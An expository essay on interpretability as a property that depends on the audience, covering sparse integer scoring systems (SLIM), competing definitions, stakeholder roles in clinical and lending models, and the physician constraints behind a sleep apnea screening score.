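# Interpretability as a property that depends on the audience, and how operational constraints build it into predictive models

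## What interpretability means when it depends on the reader

In machine learning, a predictive model is a formula or set of rules that a computer fits to past cases and then uses to predict new ones. Hospitals, courts and lenders use such models. Interpretability is how well a given person can understand a model for a given purpose. A model that is clear to one reader can be opaque to another, and checking a model for errors takes a different kind of understanding from using it to care for a patient. A model's audience is everyone who must use, check or approve its predictions, or who is affected by them. Researchers often call a model that nobody can follow a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also uses the term for models that a company keeps secret.

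*Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) fits two quite different models to predict whether a breast tumour is malignant from ratings, up to 10, of properties of its cells, such as the uniformity of their size. One is a scoring system, a model whose user adds and subtracts a few small numbers to get a prediction. The user multiplies the cell-size rating by 4 and the rating for bare nuclei by 2, adds the results, and predicts malignancy if the total exceeds 17. The other is a checklist of eight properties. The user counts how many have a rating of 3 or more and predicts malignancy if there are at least five. On test tumours, the scoring system was wrong 3.4% of the time and the checklist 4.8%. Both error rates are averages over ten rounds of testing, and the results varied between rounds by more than the gap between the two models. The published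 figures label the high totals "benign", which looks like a slip, because an earlier paper on the same method, *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013), treats a high total of such ratings as a sign of malignancy.

Suppose a doctor is quick at arithmetic and wants to depend on as few laboratory ratings as possible. The two-line score suits this doctor well. A colleague works from checklists all day, dislikes multiplying, and would not trust a model that leaves out six of the eight properties on the list. The longer model is easier for this colleague, and Ustun and Rudin say a major benefit of such tables is that the user has no mathematical expression to compute. No single ranking of the two models by interpretability would serve both readers.

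Ustun and Rudin conclude that interpretability is "subjective" and "multifaceted". They write that audiences differ in the form of knowledge they prefer, their exposure to the data and their expertise. They draw on Rüping's doctoral thesis, *Learning Interpretable Models* (2006), in which he gives more concrete examples. People differ in whether they want the data plotted in shapes and colours or described in a short text, whether they reason best from a formal model or from single examples, and how soon they give up on a long inspection. Their schooling also determines whether they can read a probability distribution.

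Ustun and Rudin also broaden the term in a second way, saying that interpretability determines both how easy a model is to understand in a field and how likely people there are to use it. In the 2013 paper, a model was interpretable if it was easy to understand and practical if it was easy to use. Under the broader meaning, a requirement that has little to do with understanding, such as a limit on false alarms, can still count as a matter of interpretability.

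### Three adjustable qualities and their drawbacks

Modellers, on this account, tailor a model to its audience by adjusting several qualities at once, and Ustun and Rudin discuss three.

The usual argument for sparsity, the use of few input variables or terms, comes from the psychologist George Miller, who concluded in 1956 that people can deal with only about seven things at once, give or take two. This is weak support for a limit on model size, because Miller was counting ideas, not variables. Rüping points out that a doctor can group many symptoms, vital signs and images under the name of one illness and then reason with the name. Very short models can also put experts off. Rüping reports a case in which experts called short decision trees (branching sequences of tests) "unnatural" and complained that they gave too little information, although the trees were significantly more accurate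 than the experts. Sparsity hardly makes sense for photographs. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

Expository power is how readily a reader can compare the influence of one input with that of another. People are poor at judging how three or more variables relate to each other. A linear model helps because it multiplies each input by a fixed weight, its coefficient, and adds up the results, so a reader can compare the weights directly. Small whole-number weights make this easier. In the tumour score, a reader can see that a point of cell size counts twice as much as a point of bare nuclei. Inputs measured in different units are harder to compare. Ustun and Rudin give the example of a rule for violent crime with weights of 0.0001 per resident, −3 per park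 and 60 per theft in the past year, in which the tiny first weight is multiplied by a very large number of residents.

A more serious drawback is that the weights of a linear model can change, even in sign, depending on which other inputs it includes (Lipton, 2016, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader can therefore understand how a weight contributes to the model's sum and still draw a false conclusion about vaccines.

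Monotonicity means that raising an input can move the prediction in only one direction. In a linear model, the modeller enforces it with a sign constraint, which prevents a coefficient from being negative or from being positive. Ustun and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which someone who believes that fighting lowers happiness in a marriage can force the coefficient of fighting to be negative. Without that constraint, correlations among the inputs may make the coefficient positive, and an expert who sees the wrong sign may reject the whole model.

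To support monotonicity, Ustun and Rudin cite Rüping's sentence "rhinoceroses can fly" as an illustration that people find a fact understandable when they already know it. Rüping, however, used the sentence to show that understanding a claim is different from believing it. Everybody understands the sentence and can even reason about what it would mean for aircraft safety, but hardly anybody believes it. The remark that people understand what they already know comes later in Rüping's thesis, as a separate rule of thumb, and mostly concerns users with long experience of one learning method.

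The original distinction shows the drawback of monotonicity. A sign constraint makes a model easier to believe but not easier to read, since a coefficient of −3 is no harder to read than one of 3. Ustun and Rudin note that the constraint may even make the model more accurate if the expert's belief is right. But if the belief is wrong, the constraint hides the evidence against it, which is a loss for anyone who hopes to learn from the model. Rüping remarks that patterns are more informative when they contradict what people already know.

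### Competing definitions

Lipton objects, more basically, that "interpretability" has no single meaning. Lipton finds three ideas in transparency alone. A person may be able to work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time (simulatability), attach a plain meaning to each input and weight (decomposability), or know how the training procedure behaves, for instance that it always arrives at the same solution (algorithmic transparency). A linear model with thousands of inputs can be algorithmically transparent without being simulatable, and a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Anyone who calls a model interpretable should therefore define the term first. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" time is subjective, but holds that the limits of human cognition restrict disagreement about it to several orders of magnitude, so some models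 are too big for any reader to work through.

Lipton distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's behaviour that someone produces after training, without changing the model. It may be a sentence, a map of the regions of an image that most affect the output, or a list of similar past cases. This is useful when audiences differ, because one model can come with a separate explanation for each. If each audience has its own model instead, two doctors can reach different conclusions about the same patient. For example, a tumour rated 3 for both cell size and bare nuclei and 1 for everything else scores 18 on the two-line score, which classifies it as malignant, but meets only two of the eight conditions on the checklist, which classifies it as benign.

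The objection to post-hoc explanations is that they may be false. Rudin writes that the most common kind is a second model that imitates the first. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and even where they agree, it may rest on different inputs. Lipton values post-hoc explanation because it doesn't reduce accuracy, but also warns that an explanation designed to placate subjective demands can be plausible and misleading. The same warning applies to a model tailored to its readers, because their satisfaction with it is weak evidence that they have understood it.

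Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. They argue that people need it when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail or fully capture fairness in a formula, so a person has to examine the reasoning. What that person needs varies. A bedside decision leaves little time, whereas a scientist may spend days with a model. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, and a hospital ethicist may care mainly about whether decisions are ethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these as hypotheses to test in experiments.

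Rudin and colleagues focus more on the model than on the reader. They define an interpretable model as one that "obeys a domain-specific set of constraints" that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Modellers can act on this definition because a computer can check whether a model obeys a constraint, though not whether a surgeon has understood the model. But a domain can include more than one audience, and both readers of the tumour models work in the same domain. Obeying the constraints also does not guarantee understanding, and Rudin and colleagues concede that models produced this way would not necessarily be interpretable enough for use in practice.

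Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complain that existing definitions give no guidance on design, and propose a formal test. Let *m* be the model, *h* the reader's own way of drawing conclusions, and τ a translation of the model's inputs and outputs into the reader's terms. The model is interpretable to that reader if, for every input *x*,

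τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*))

In words, the reader must reach the same conclusion by translating the model's prediction as by translating the facts and reasoning from them alone. If the equation holds for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable, so interpretability is a matter of degree. Checking every input is feasible only for small problems, since an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. The result also depends on what *h* includes. If *h* is a doctor who has the score card, the tumour score passes easily. But if *h* is what the doctor believed beforehand, a model must agree with the doctor to pass, so a true but surprising model fails.

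Other recent work also ties interpretability to a reader. Leblanc and Germain (2023), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, dispute that a model has a fixed degree of interpretability. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explanation methods, defines interpretability by the "meaningful understanding" an observer can derive, and what counts as meaningful depends on the observer's task and background knowledge. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) requires a model to share its user's vocabulary and to stay within what that user can reason about. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) urges researchers to state their intended audience and the decisions they want to support. There is wide agreement that the reader matters, but less agreement on how to measure what a reader has understood. *GFGE* presents its definition as a working one rather than a scale.

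### Baseline qualities and audience-specific requirements

It helps a model builder to know which properties to give every user and which to add on request. Rüping's thesis comes close to making this distinction, though none of these sources makes it in exactly these terms. The thesis lists four rules of thumb: use few features and parameters, split a problem into independent parts, explain with examples and basic features, and stay with what the user already knows. Rüping observes that the first two describe a model's complexity independently of the user, while the other two take the user's prior knowledge into account.

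A baseline quality is a property that a modelling method gives every model it produces, regardless of the user. An audience-specific requirement is a property that a particular audience demands before it will use or accept a model. Ustun and Rudin's method for fitting scoring systems, the Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM), can be read as involving both. Every SLIM model has small whole-number coefficients, and the training procedure always penalises extra terms. The modeller adds a ceiling on false alarms only when a group of doctors asks for one. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, Ustun and Rudin (2015) call such requirements operational constraints, which the modeller writes into the training problem as conditions on the model's form or performance.

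The same property can be a baseline quality in one case and a particular audience's demand in another. Sparsity is a baseline quality when a penalty on the number of terms favours short models for everybody. It is one audience's demand when somebody sets a limit of five terms, having decided that a sixth would not fit on the card or in the user's memory. The classification also depends on the method. SLIM already produces whole-number points, but a modeller who starts from logistic regression, whose coefficients usually run to several decimal places, would treat them as a special request from physicians. Even a baseline quality favours some readers over others, and the colleague with the checklist has little use for well-chosen multipliers. The distinction helps to keep track of who asked for a property and why, but it does not sort properties into two fixed lists.

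### Preferences and demands in the training problem

Ustun and Rudin put all of these wishes into one optimization problem:

minimize Loss(λ) + *C*·Φ(λ), subject to λ ∈ *L*

Here λ is the list of the model's coefficients, and Loss(λ) measures the model's errors on the training data. In the recommended version, the loss is the share of training cases the model gets wrong. Φ(λ) is a penalty, for example the number of terms, and *C* is the weight on that penalty. *L* is the set of allowed coefficient lists.

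The penalty Φ expresses soft preferences, which the modeller will give up for enough extra accuracy, while the set *L* expresses hard constraints, which the model must meet. The models that meet every hard constraint make up the feasible set, and a model outside it cannot be selected, however accurate it is.

Suppose Φ counts terms, and one model has two terms and errs on 4% of the training cases, while another has five terms and errs on 2%. With a penalty of *C* = 0.01 per term, the short model's total is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 and the long model's is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, so the short model has the lower total. With half that penalty, the totals are 0.05 and 0.045, and the long model has the lower one. A hard limit of four terms would rule out the long model whatever the value of *C*.

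Because the loss counts errors directly, *C* is the most training accuracy that the modeller will sacrifice to remove one term. Ustun and Rudin made the two-line tumour score with *C* = 0.025, so each term had to raise training accuracy by at least 2.5 percentage points. With *N* training cases and *P* available inputs, a value of *C* below 1/(*NP*) gives the most accurate model in the feasible set on the training data, and a value above 1 − 1/*N* gives the sparsest. Many common methods replace the error count with a smoother quantity that is easier to minimize, and *C* then no longer has this meaning. Keeping the exact count requires solving an integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

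Soft preferences can apply to specific inputs and coefficient sizes. A modeller who prefers one input to another can give the second a penalty that is 0.02 higher, so that it enters the model only if it brings two extra percentage points of accuracy. For readers who can use large multipliers but prefer small ones, a modeller can set a penalty of 0.01 for a coefficient between 1 and 10 and 0.05 for one between 11 and 100. Ustun and Rudin show how to impose hard constraints, such as allowing at most ten inputs, or allowing heart attack and hypertension as inputs only if stroke is also included.

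Hard constraints can apply to a model's performance as well as its form. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that a model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags. If 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 180 of them along with 120 of the 800 healthy patients, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 15%. Overall accuracy can be high even when either rate is poor. If one person in a hundred has a heart attack, a model that never predicts heart attacks is 99% accurate but has a TPR of zero. One of Ustun and Rudin's examples caps the FPR at 20% and maximizes the TPR within that cap. Another allows the model to flag at most 25% of people, because the organization lacks the resources to act on more.

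A cap of this kind does not make a model easier to read. That may be why the 2015 paper by Ustun and Rudin uses the same equation as in 2014 but replaces the names "interpretability penalty" and "interpretability set" with the narrower, more accurate "coefficient penalty" and "coefficient set".

Both baseline and audience-specific qualities can be hard constraints or soft preferences. In SLIM, for example, whole-number coefficients are a hard constraint and having few terms is a soft preference, and both are baseline qualities. An audience-specific requirement belongs among the hard constraints because the audience would refuse a model without it, but an audience's milder wishes fit better in Φ. The choice matters because adding a hard constraint cannot enlarge the feasible set, so the best attainable value of the training objective can only stay the same or get worse.

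How much a constraint worsens a model depends on the data. Rudin and colleagues find that there is almost always some trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, especially in extremely small models, but they find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Part of their reason is the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the existence of many different models with nearly equal accuracy on the same data. A new constraint is likely to leave some good models available when there are many to choose from. If there are few, an audience that insists on five terms, a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% may find that no model meets all three requirements, and it will have to drop one.

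## What different people ask of the same model

A modeller has to know an audience's requirements before writing them into the training problem, and the obvious way to learn them is to ask. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies in banking, health care, transport, social media and other industries, for an average of 52 minutes each. They first recruited people they knew, then asked them to suggest others. Seventeen of the 22 were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the rest were software engineers, product managers and a user experience researcher. The interviewers asked when interpretability came up at work, why it mattered and who else it involved, then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

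### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues describe three roles. Builders design, test and install a model. Breakers know the subject, the product or the law well enough to find faults in the model, though they may know little about machine learning. Doctors, business analysts, product managers and auditors can be breakers. Consumers use the model's output, as a physician uses a mortality score. One person can have more than one role.

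The work also has three stages. The first begins before there is a model, when builders choose the input variables. P9, a data scientist in finance (the study identifies participants by number), asks the client what they think drives the outcome and goes through the available variables with them. P5, a data engineer at a major bank, has to convince a risk officer that the bank needs the model and that the model will not be biased. In the second stage, builders compare candidate models and test them on cases where the breakers know what should happen. The third stage begins when the model goes into use. P9 says that when a bank refuses a loan, its sales representatives are often more curious about the reason than the customer is. P6, the head of AI at a bank, explains that the representatives want reasons they can act on to turn refusals into loans.

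P12, who oversees more than 50 models at an internet company, realised that she could build many users' expectations into a model as monotonicity constraints. Her team can then guarantee that a higher grade average or law school admission test score is "never hurting" an applicant. P12 says that users then trust the model more and feel more strongly that they understand it, although she does not report testing their understanding.

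Users' expectations can also be wrong. P2, a consultant, speaks of a client's "superstition", a belief that something is always true when it may only be folk wisdom. As a partial safeguard, P12 asks what is going on in the data when a constraint badly reduces accuracy, though she complains that the tools for finding out are poor. This check will detect a belief that the data strongly contradict, but it will miss a false belief that barely reduces accuracy when imposed as a constraint.

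Other requests change what users see alongside the prediction. Doctors told P22, a data scientist in health care, that they always looked at five things and that a prediction had to come with them. A ranking of 200 inputs was no use to them, and neither was a top ten if they couldn't act on the items in it. The team needed several discussions to settle on the right set.

Hong and colleagues conclude from accounts like these that people in an organization negotiate interpretability among themselves, and that it isn't a fixed property of a model or of one person's relationship to it. P16, a doctor who works on hospital models, describes feedback meetings about every three weeks, "over, and over, and over again". P9 spent a long time winning the trust of his company's auditors and lawyers, and his team gained more freedom to choose models in return. Strictly speaking, these people are negotiating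 what a model must do and how much explanation is enough, which is different from how well anyone understands it. Trust can also spread through an organization without understanding, and P21, who works on user experience at a software company, worries that people accept AI systems because everyone around them already has.

### Interpretable to whom?

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) divides people more finely, by their relationship to the system. Creators build or own it. Operators enter the data and receive the output, and executors make the decisions that the output informs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, and data-subjects are the people whose personal data is in the training set. Examiners audit or investigate the system.

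The distinction between operators and executors is useful in a bank. The employee who meets the customer operates the system, but senior staff have already decided which scores lead to which offers, so they are the executors. The hospital case is harder, and Tomsett and colleagues report debating it among themselves. A doctor chooses which treatments to recommend and answers to the medical authorities for that choice. But the patient decides whether to accept the treatment, or a parent or other representative decides if the patient is a child or cannot make decisions.

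Executors mainly need explanations of particular outputs, whereas creators also need to see the system's internal workings. Data-subjects may never see an output, so they can only benefit from information about the system and its training data. If a hospital deletes a former patient's records at their request, a neural network trained on those records will behave as before until somebody retrains it, but a method that compares each new case with stored ones will change immediately. Examiners may need to recover the explanation that the system gave at the time of a decision and to test what it would have done with other inputs. That can take a great deal of work if the model has been updating itself since.

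These needs can conflict. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may fear that applicants who understand the system will game it. Tomsett and colleagues accept that the system's owner will ultimately decide how much each role gets to see. In the lending case, the lender decides what to disclose and has a reason to disclose little.

### Separating what people know from what they need

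*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects that roles like these mix up expertise with need. Role frameworks assign tools for examining single predictions to creators, who know the most about machine learning, but an auditor with much less technical knowledge may want to examine predictions just as closely. Doctors and patients can both be "consumers" despite their very different medical knowledge, and the label "executors" doesn't distinguish them either, because both make decisions. A person's needs may also change as they gain experience with a model, even if their role stays the same.

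The objection applies to newer work too. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) assign a level of knowledge to each of four roles, and rate patients and customers low on both the subject and the technology. They allow that one person may have several roles, but a patient who has lived with an illness for twenty years may still know things about it that the doctor does not.

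Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge may be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it may concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. Needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives:

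- to debug or improve the model
- to check that it complies with rules
- to work out how to act on its output
- to justify an action to others
- to find out how one's own data is used
- to learn about the subject
- to contest a decision

The lowest level consists of tasks, such as judging whether a prediction is reliable or finding out which information the model uses. One task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination helps both a patient who wants to contest a decision and an auditor checking compliance.

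Suresh and colleagues applied this scheme to 58 papers on interpretability. Of these, 21 discussed debugging and 21 discussed justifying an action, but only seven discussed contesting a decision and six discussed the use of one's data. The papers on these last two objectives mostly gave legal arguments for them and did not develop methods to meet them.

Some evidence suggests that what people need from a model does not depend only on how much they know about AI. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel that included health professionals, software developers, patients and medical students. Before and after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do, participants rated how much transparency they would require to accept various uses of AI. The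 average rating for each use rose by at most 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, far less than the differences between participants. A longer briefing might have had more effect.

Patients also differ from one another. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one patient saw no reason to know whether a doctor had used AI, just as he wouldn't ask a plumber about tools. Another wanted to be told when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A patient in *The Significance of a Cerebrovascular Accident Outcome Prediction Model* (2025), a study of stroke care, disliked percentages because they felt nobody could say what 90% means. Classifying these patients as "decision-subjects" or as having "low medical knowledge" would not have been enough to predict their answers.

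The scheme's disadvantage is that almost anyone might have almost any objective. It works well as an interview checklist, but a role is a better guide to what to expect from someone who hasn't been interviewed yet. The scheme also omits needs that a company imposes on its users. For instance, P16 would ideally know when the model is right and then persuade people to follow it, but Suresh and colleagues deliberately left out persuasion because that goal does not come from the person being persuaded.

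### One risk score and four people

A risk score at University Hospital Zurich shows how much the two frameworks differ in practice. It predicts whether patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm will develop delayed cerebral ischemia, a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain, within 48 hours. The score is the average of two models' predictions, one based on facts known at admission and the other on laboratory results that change during the stay.

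*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the design of this system for about a year, using a survey of 95 doctors and nurses, a focus group, and 11 interviews with clinicians and developers. The developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, so the display included Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the prediction. One senior doctor replied, "I am not a mathematician." To judge whether the score made sense clinically, this doctor wanted to know whether the patient had had a scan on the day the risk was high, whether the ischemia actually occurred, and whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull.

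The study did not include patients or auditors, so their entries in the table below follow from the frameworks alone.

| Person | Role and main needs, following Tomsett and colleagues | Further needs suggested by the objectives of Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Operator and executor: enter the right data and see why the score is high, in order to treat the patient well | Justify the treatment to the family; report errors in the model; learn about the disease |
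| Patient or relative | Decision-subject, and perhaps executor: know the reasons for a decision and be able to challenge it | Find out how the hospital uses the patient's data; point out errors |
| Auditor | Examiner: recover past scores and explanations, and test other inputs | Contest a decision on a patient's behalf |
| Developer | Creator: see how the model works in order to improve it | Show that the model complies with the rules; learn about the disease |

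The frameworks differ most on the patient. Tomsett and colleagues assign questions about the use of data to data-subjects, here the 143 earlier patients whose records the team used to develop the score. A new patient becomes a data-subject only if the hospital later trains on their records too. For Suresh and colleagues, the new patient may want to know how data are used regardless of role. They also expect patients to be good at noticing some errors; a relative, for example, may know that the record wrongly lists diabetes. But Tomsett's role framework makes it easier to remember the 143 earlier patients, who are absent when the score is used, and the auditor's need for an archive of old explanations.

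### Which requests can become constraints

A modeller could build some of these requests into the training problem. One Zurich doctor accepted that a standard grade of the bleed's severity should influence the prediction, because research had established the link, but doubted that white blood cells should. A modeller could satisfy this doctor by allowing only inputs supported by the medical literature and adding a sign constraint so that a more severe bleed never lowers the score. Another doctor needed to see within minutes whether a result made sense, which is a reason to limit the number of terms. An auditor might require the modeller to leave out the patient's sex, or to keep the false positive rates for men and women within a few percentage points of each other.

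A hard constraint that allows only established inputs would rule out discovering new ones, but a soft preference for familiar inputs would leave room for that. In a third interview comment, the doctor discussed creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, which kept appearing as a contributor although the literature did not link it to the ischemia. The doctor found this hard to trust, but added that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new biomarker.

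Limiting the number of inputs can also let one screen satisfy two audiences. P22's doctors wanted to see five things, but patients interviewed for *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* (2025) generally wanted to see every input to a risk prediction, including those they could not change. If a model uses 60 inputs, a screen showing five will suit the doctors but omit most of what the patients wanted. The same screen can serve both groups if the model uses only the doctors' five inputs, provided those predict well enough.

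Many requests, however, concern things outside the formula. To show whether the patient had a scan, the hospital must connect the score to its records system. The doctors also wanted the score to reflect physical examinations, such as whether a patient can still move an arm, but somebody has to record those findings before any model can use them. The question about mannitol is harder because the model learned which measurements tend to accompany ischemia, not what happens when a doctor changes them, and a sign constraint wouldn't alter that. The hospital is responsible for plain labels for patients, archives for auditors and a procedure for challenging decisions, whatever model it uses.

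This last group may include what people want most. When Bjelogrlic and colleagues asked their panel to sort possible transparency measures by importance, 84% called the right to request human review of an automated decision essential. An explanation of the deciding factors, documentation of the training data, and a statement of the model's confidence tied for second, at 68% each. A short scoring system would help explain the deciding factors, but it would not make a human reviewer available.

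### Who can act, and whether people read the output alike

Two papers from 2026 propose tests for interpretability research that are relevant to these differences. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* is about deep neural networks, but its main test applies to any model. Under this test, researchers should name their audience and say what those people can do with a finding and how, if possible with code or explicit instructions. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the finding. Findings can then be compared by how precisely they specify the action and how much evidence there is that it works.

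By this standard, the Shapley values in Zurich might help a developer, who could investigate or remove a suspicious input, but the senior doctor had no use for most of them. The paper also lists the kind of output each audience needs, and the objection from Suresh and colleagues could be raised against this list. It gives policymakers and auditors summaries of the whole system, but an auditor investigating a complaint may need to examine one patient's score.

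Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade interpretation methods on five tiers, most of which require stronger evidence than the one before. The first tier requires an accurate model and an explanation that is faithful to it and relevant to its users. The second requires checks by independent experts. The third covers whether the output is stable and whether different stakeholders read it the same way. To a statistician, for example, "bias" is a systematic error in an estimate, while a regulator may take it to mean discrimination. The fourth tier covers performance on other data and tasks, and the fifth requires new experiments or other outside evidence to confirm what people learned from the method.

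Lists of needs can miss that two people may be satisfied with the same number but understand it differently. The third tier addresses this problem. In a screenshot of the Zurich system, the two models give 0.91 and 0.72, and the display shows a combined risk of 0.8. A developer knows this is the average of the two outputs, but a doctor could easily take it to mean that eight in ten such patients will develop ischemia, which averaging does not guarantee. Bienefeld and colleagues warn of another misreading, in which a doctor sees that lower creatinine would reduce the score and concludes that lowering it would protect the patient.

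So far, though, the third tier is more useful for raising a question than for testing a method. Sanchez and Yu give their top grade on it to iterative random forests, a method that Yu helped develop and that inspired the framework. They do so because its results are stable from run to run and its logical rules have a clear meaning "across biologists". They expect words to cause trouble between professions, but they report no comparison of biologists with people in other professions.

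### What interviews can establish

Interviews are good for finding needs that a modeller would not have guessed, such as the sales representatives' interest in refused loans or the Zurich doctor's question about the scan. They also reveal the reasons for a request, which help the modeller decide whether to treat it as a hard constraint or a soft preference. But the answers depend on who is interviewed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly interviewed data scientists and did not reach every role they describe. For instance, the doctors' request for five things comes from P22's account.

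People may also change their minds when they see what they asked for. In Zurich, clinicians initially agreed that explanations were important and were generally keen to use the system, but they found the Shapley values unhelpful when they tried the prototype. A team that relied on their first answers would have built the wrong display, so it is safer to interview people with a working model in front of them.

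Meeting people's needs may not improve their decisions, even if the list of needs is accurate. Bjelogrlic and colleagues say that their ratings are stated preferences and do not measure how people behave. Measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring behavior, and explanations do not reliably increase trust. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a review of ten studies in which explanations increased clinicians' trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two. Giving clinicians what they trust may sometimes make a system less useful. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a study of early warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which clinicians trusted the warnings only once symptoms had appeared. The warnings therefore had to be delayed until then, which lost much of the advantage of warning early.

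## A sleep apnea screening score built to three demands from physicians

In obstructive sleep apnea, the airway repeatedly closes during sleep and interrupts breathing. Most people who have it do not know. The definitive test is polysomnography, an expensive overnight recording of brain activity, breathing, heart rate, blood oxygen and movement, so sleep clinics need a quick way to decide whom to test. Ustun and Rudin built a score for this purpose with physicians at the Massachusetts General Hospital Sleep Laboratory in Boston. The physicians said what kind of model they would accept, and the researchers wrote each demand into SLIM's training problem.

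The data came from 1,922 adults who took the test there between January 2009 and June 2013. Of these, 1,478 (76.9%) had apnea, a high share because most patients came to the laboratory with suspected apnea. The researchers had 33 yes-or-no inputs for each patient, such as whether the patient was 60 or over, had hypertension (high blood pressure) or snored. *Clinical prediction models for sleep apnea* (Ustun, Westover and colleagues, 2016) gives the number as 32 and adds that patients reported their own medical history on a questionnaire, so "hypertension" means self-reported hypertension.

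### What the physicians asked for

The physicians wanted the score to detect as many cases of apnea as possible with a false positive rate of at most 20%. The limit was meant to reduce faulty diagnoses, each of which could send someone for an unnecessary night of tests. In *Optimized Scoring Systems*, Rudin and Ustun call STOP-BANG arguably the best earlier score. It detects 83.6% of cases but wrongly flags 43.6% of people without apnea, which they consider too many for screening. Yet they also write that medical screening may call for a higher false positive rate, so that the test flags healthy people more often than it misses sick ones. These physicians chose the 20% limit, and another clinic could reasonably choose a different one.

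The physicians also wanted at most five inputs, so that other physicians could understand the model quickly. That number was a judgement too. In their 2014 account of the project, Ustun and Rudin gave the same reason for a limit of ten.

Finally, the model had to agree with established medical knowledge about risk factors. It could not, for example, subtract points for hypertension, a known risk factor for apnea. Rudin and Ustun later wrote that the physicians considered the constraints on size and signs vital to their trust in the model.

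### The integer program

SLIM searches for whole-number points. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if patient *i* has characteristic *j* and 0 otherwise, and let λⱼ be the points for that characteristic, here any whole number from −10 to 10. The patient's total is

sᵢ = λ₀ + Σⱼ λⱼxᵢⱼ

and the model predicts apnea if sᵢ is above zero. The constant λ₀ does the work of a threshold. A rule that flags everyone with more than 1 point, for instance, has λ₀ = −1. Let yᵢ be +1 if the patient has apnea and −1 if not, so that yᵢsᵢ is positive whenever the prediction is right.

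The program counts errors with an unknown ψᵢ for each patient, which must be 0 or 1 and must satisfy

Mᵢψᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢsᵢ

Here γ is a small positive margin, such as 0.5. For a patient with apnea and a total of 3, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so ψᵢ can be 0. If the total is −3, the right-hand side is 3.5, so ψᵢ must be 1, which counts as an error. The constant Mᵢ only needs to be large enough for the inequality to hold whenever ψᵢ is 1. Because the points have a fixed range, the modeller can calculate a suitable value exactly, whereas other programs of this kind rely on a large guess. Ustun and Rudin say this helps the solver prove more quickly that a model is the best available.

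Another set of 0-or-1 unknowns, the indicator variables αⱼ, keeps track of which inputs the model uses:

−10αⱼ ≤ λⱼ ≤ 10αⱼ

If αⱼ is 0, the points for that input must be 0. If αⱼ is 1, the points can take any value in their range. The whole problem is then

minimize (1/*N*)·Σᵢψᵢ + C₀·Σⱼαⱼ + ε·Σⱼ|λⱼ|

where *N* is the number of patients. The first term, the share of errors, is called the 0–1 loss, and C₀ is the price of each input in training accuracy. With 1,922 patients and C₀ = 0.01, an input has to correct at least 20 predictions to stay in the model. The modeller sets ε so low that the last term never affects accuracy or the number of inputs. It only decides between equivalent models, so that SLIM gives two inputs 1 point each instead of 2 points each.

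With 33 inputs, 21 possible coefficients for each and 201 possible values for the constant, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible models. The solver avoids trying them one by one by dividing them into groups, calculating how good the models in each group could possibly be, and discarding every group that cannot beat the best model found so far.

### From demands to formulas

The limit on false alarms uses the error variables of the *N*⁻ = 444 patients without apnea:

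(1/*N*⁻)·Σψᵢ ≤ 0.20, with the sum over patients without apnea

This allows at most 88 false alarms. (The published formula has an inequality sign reversed, which would limit correct predictions for these patients.) Methods that use a smooth approximation to the error count cannot impose the limit on false alarms directly, so their users have to try many settings to find ones that come out below 20%.

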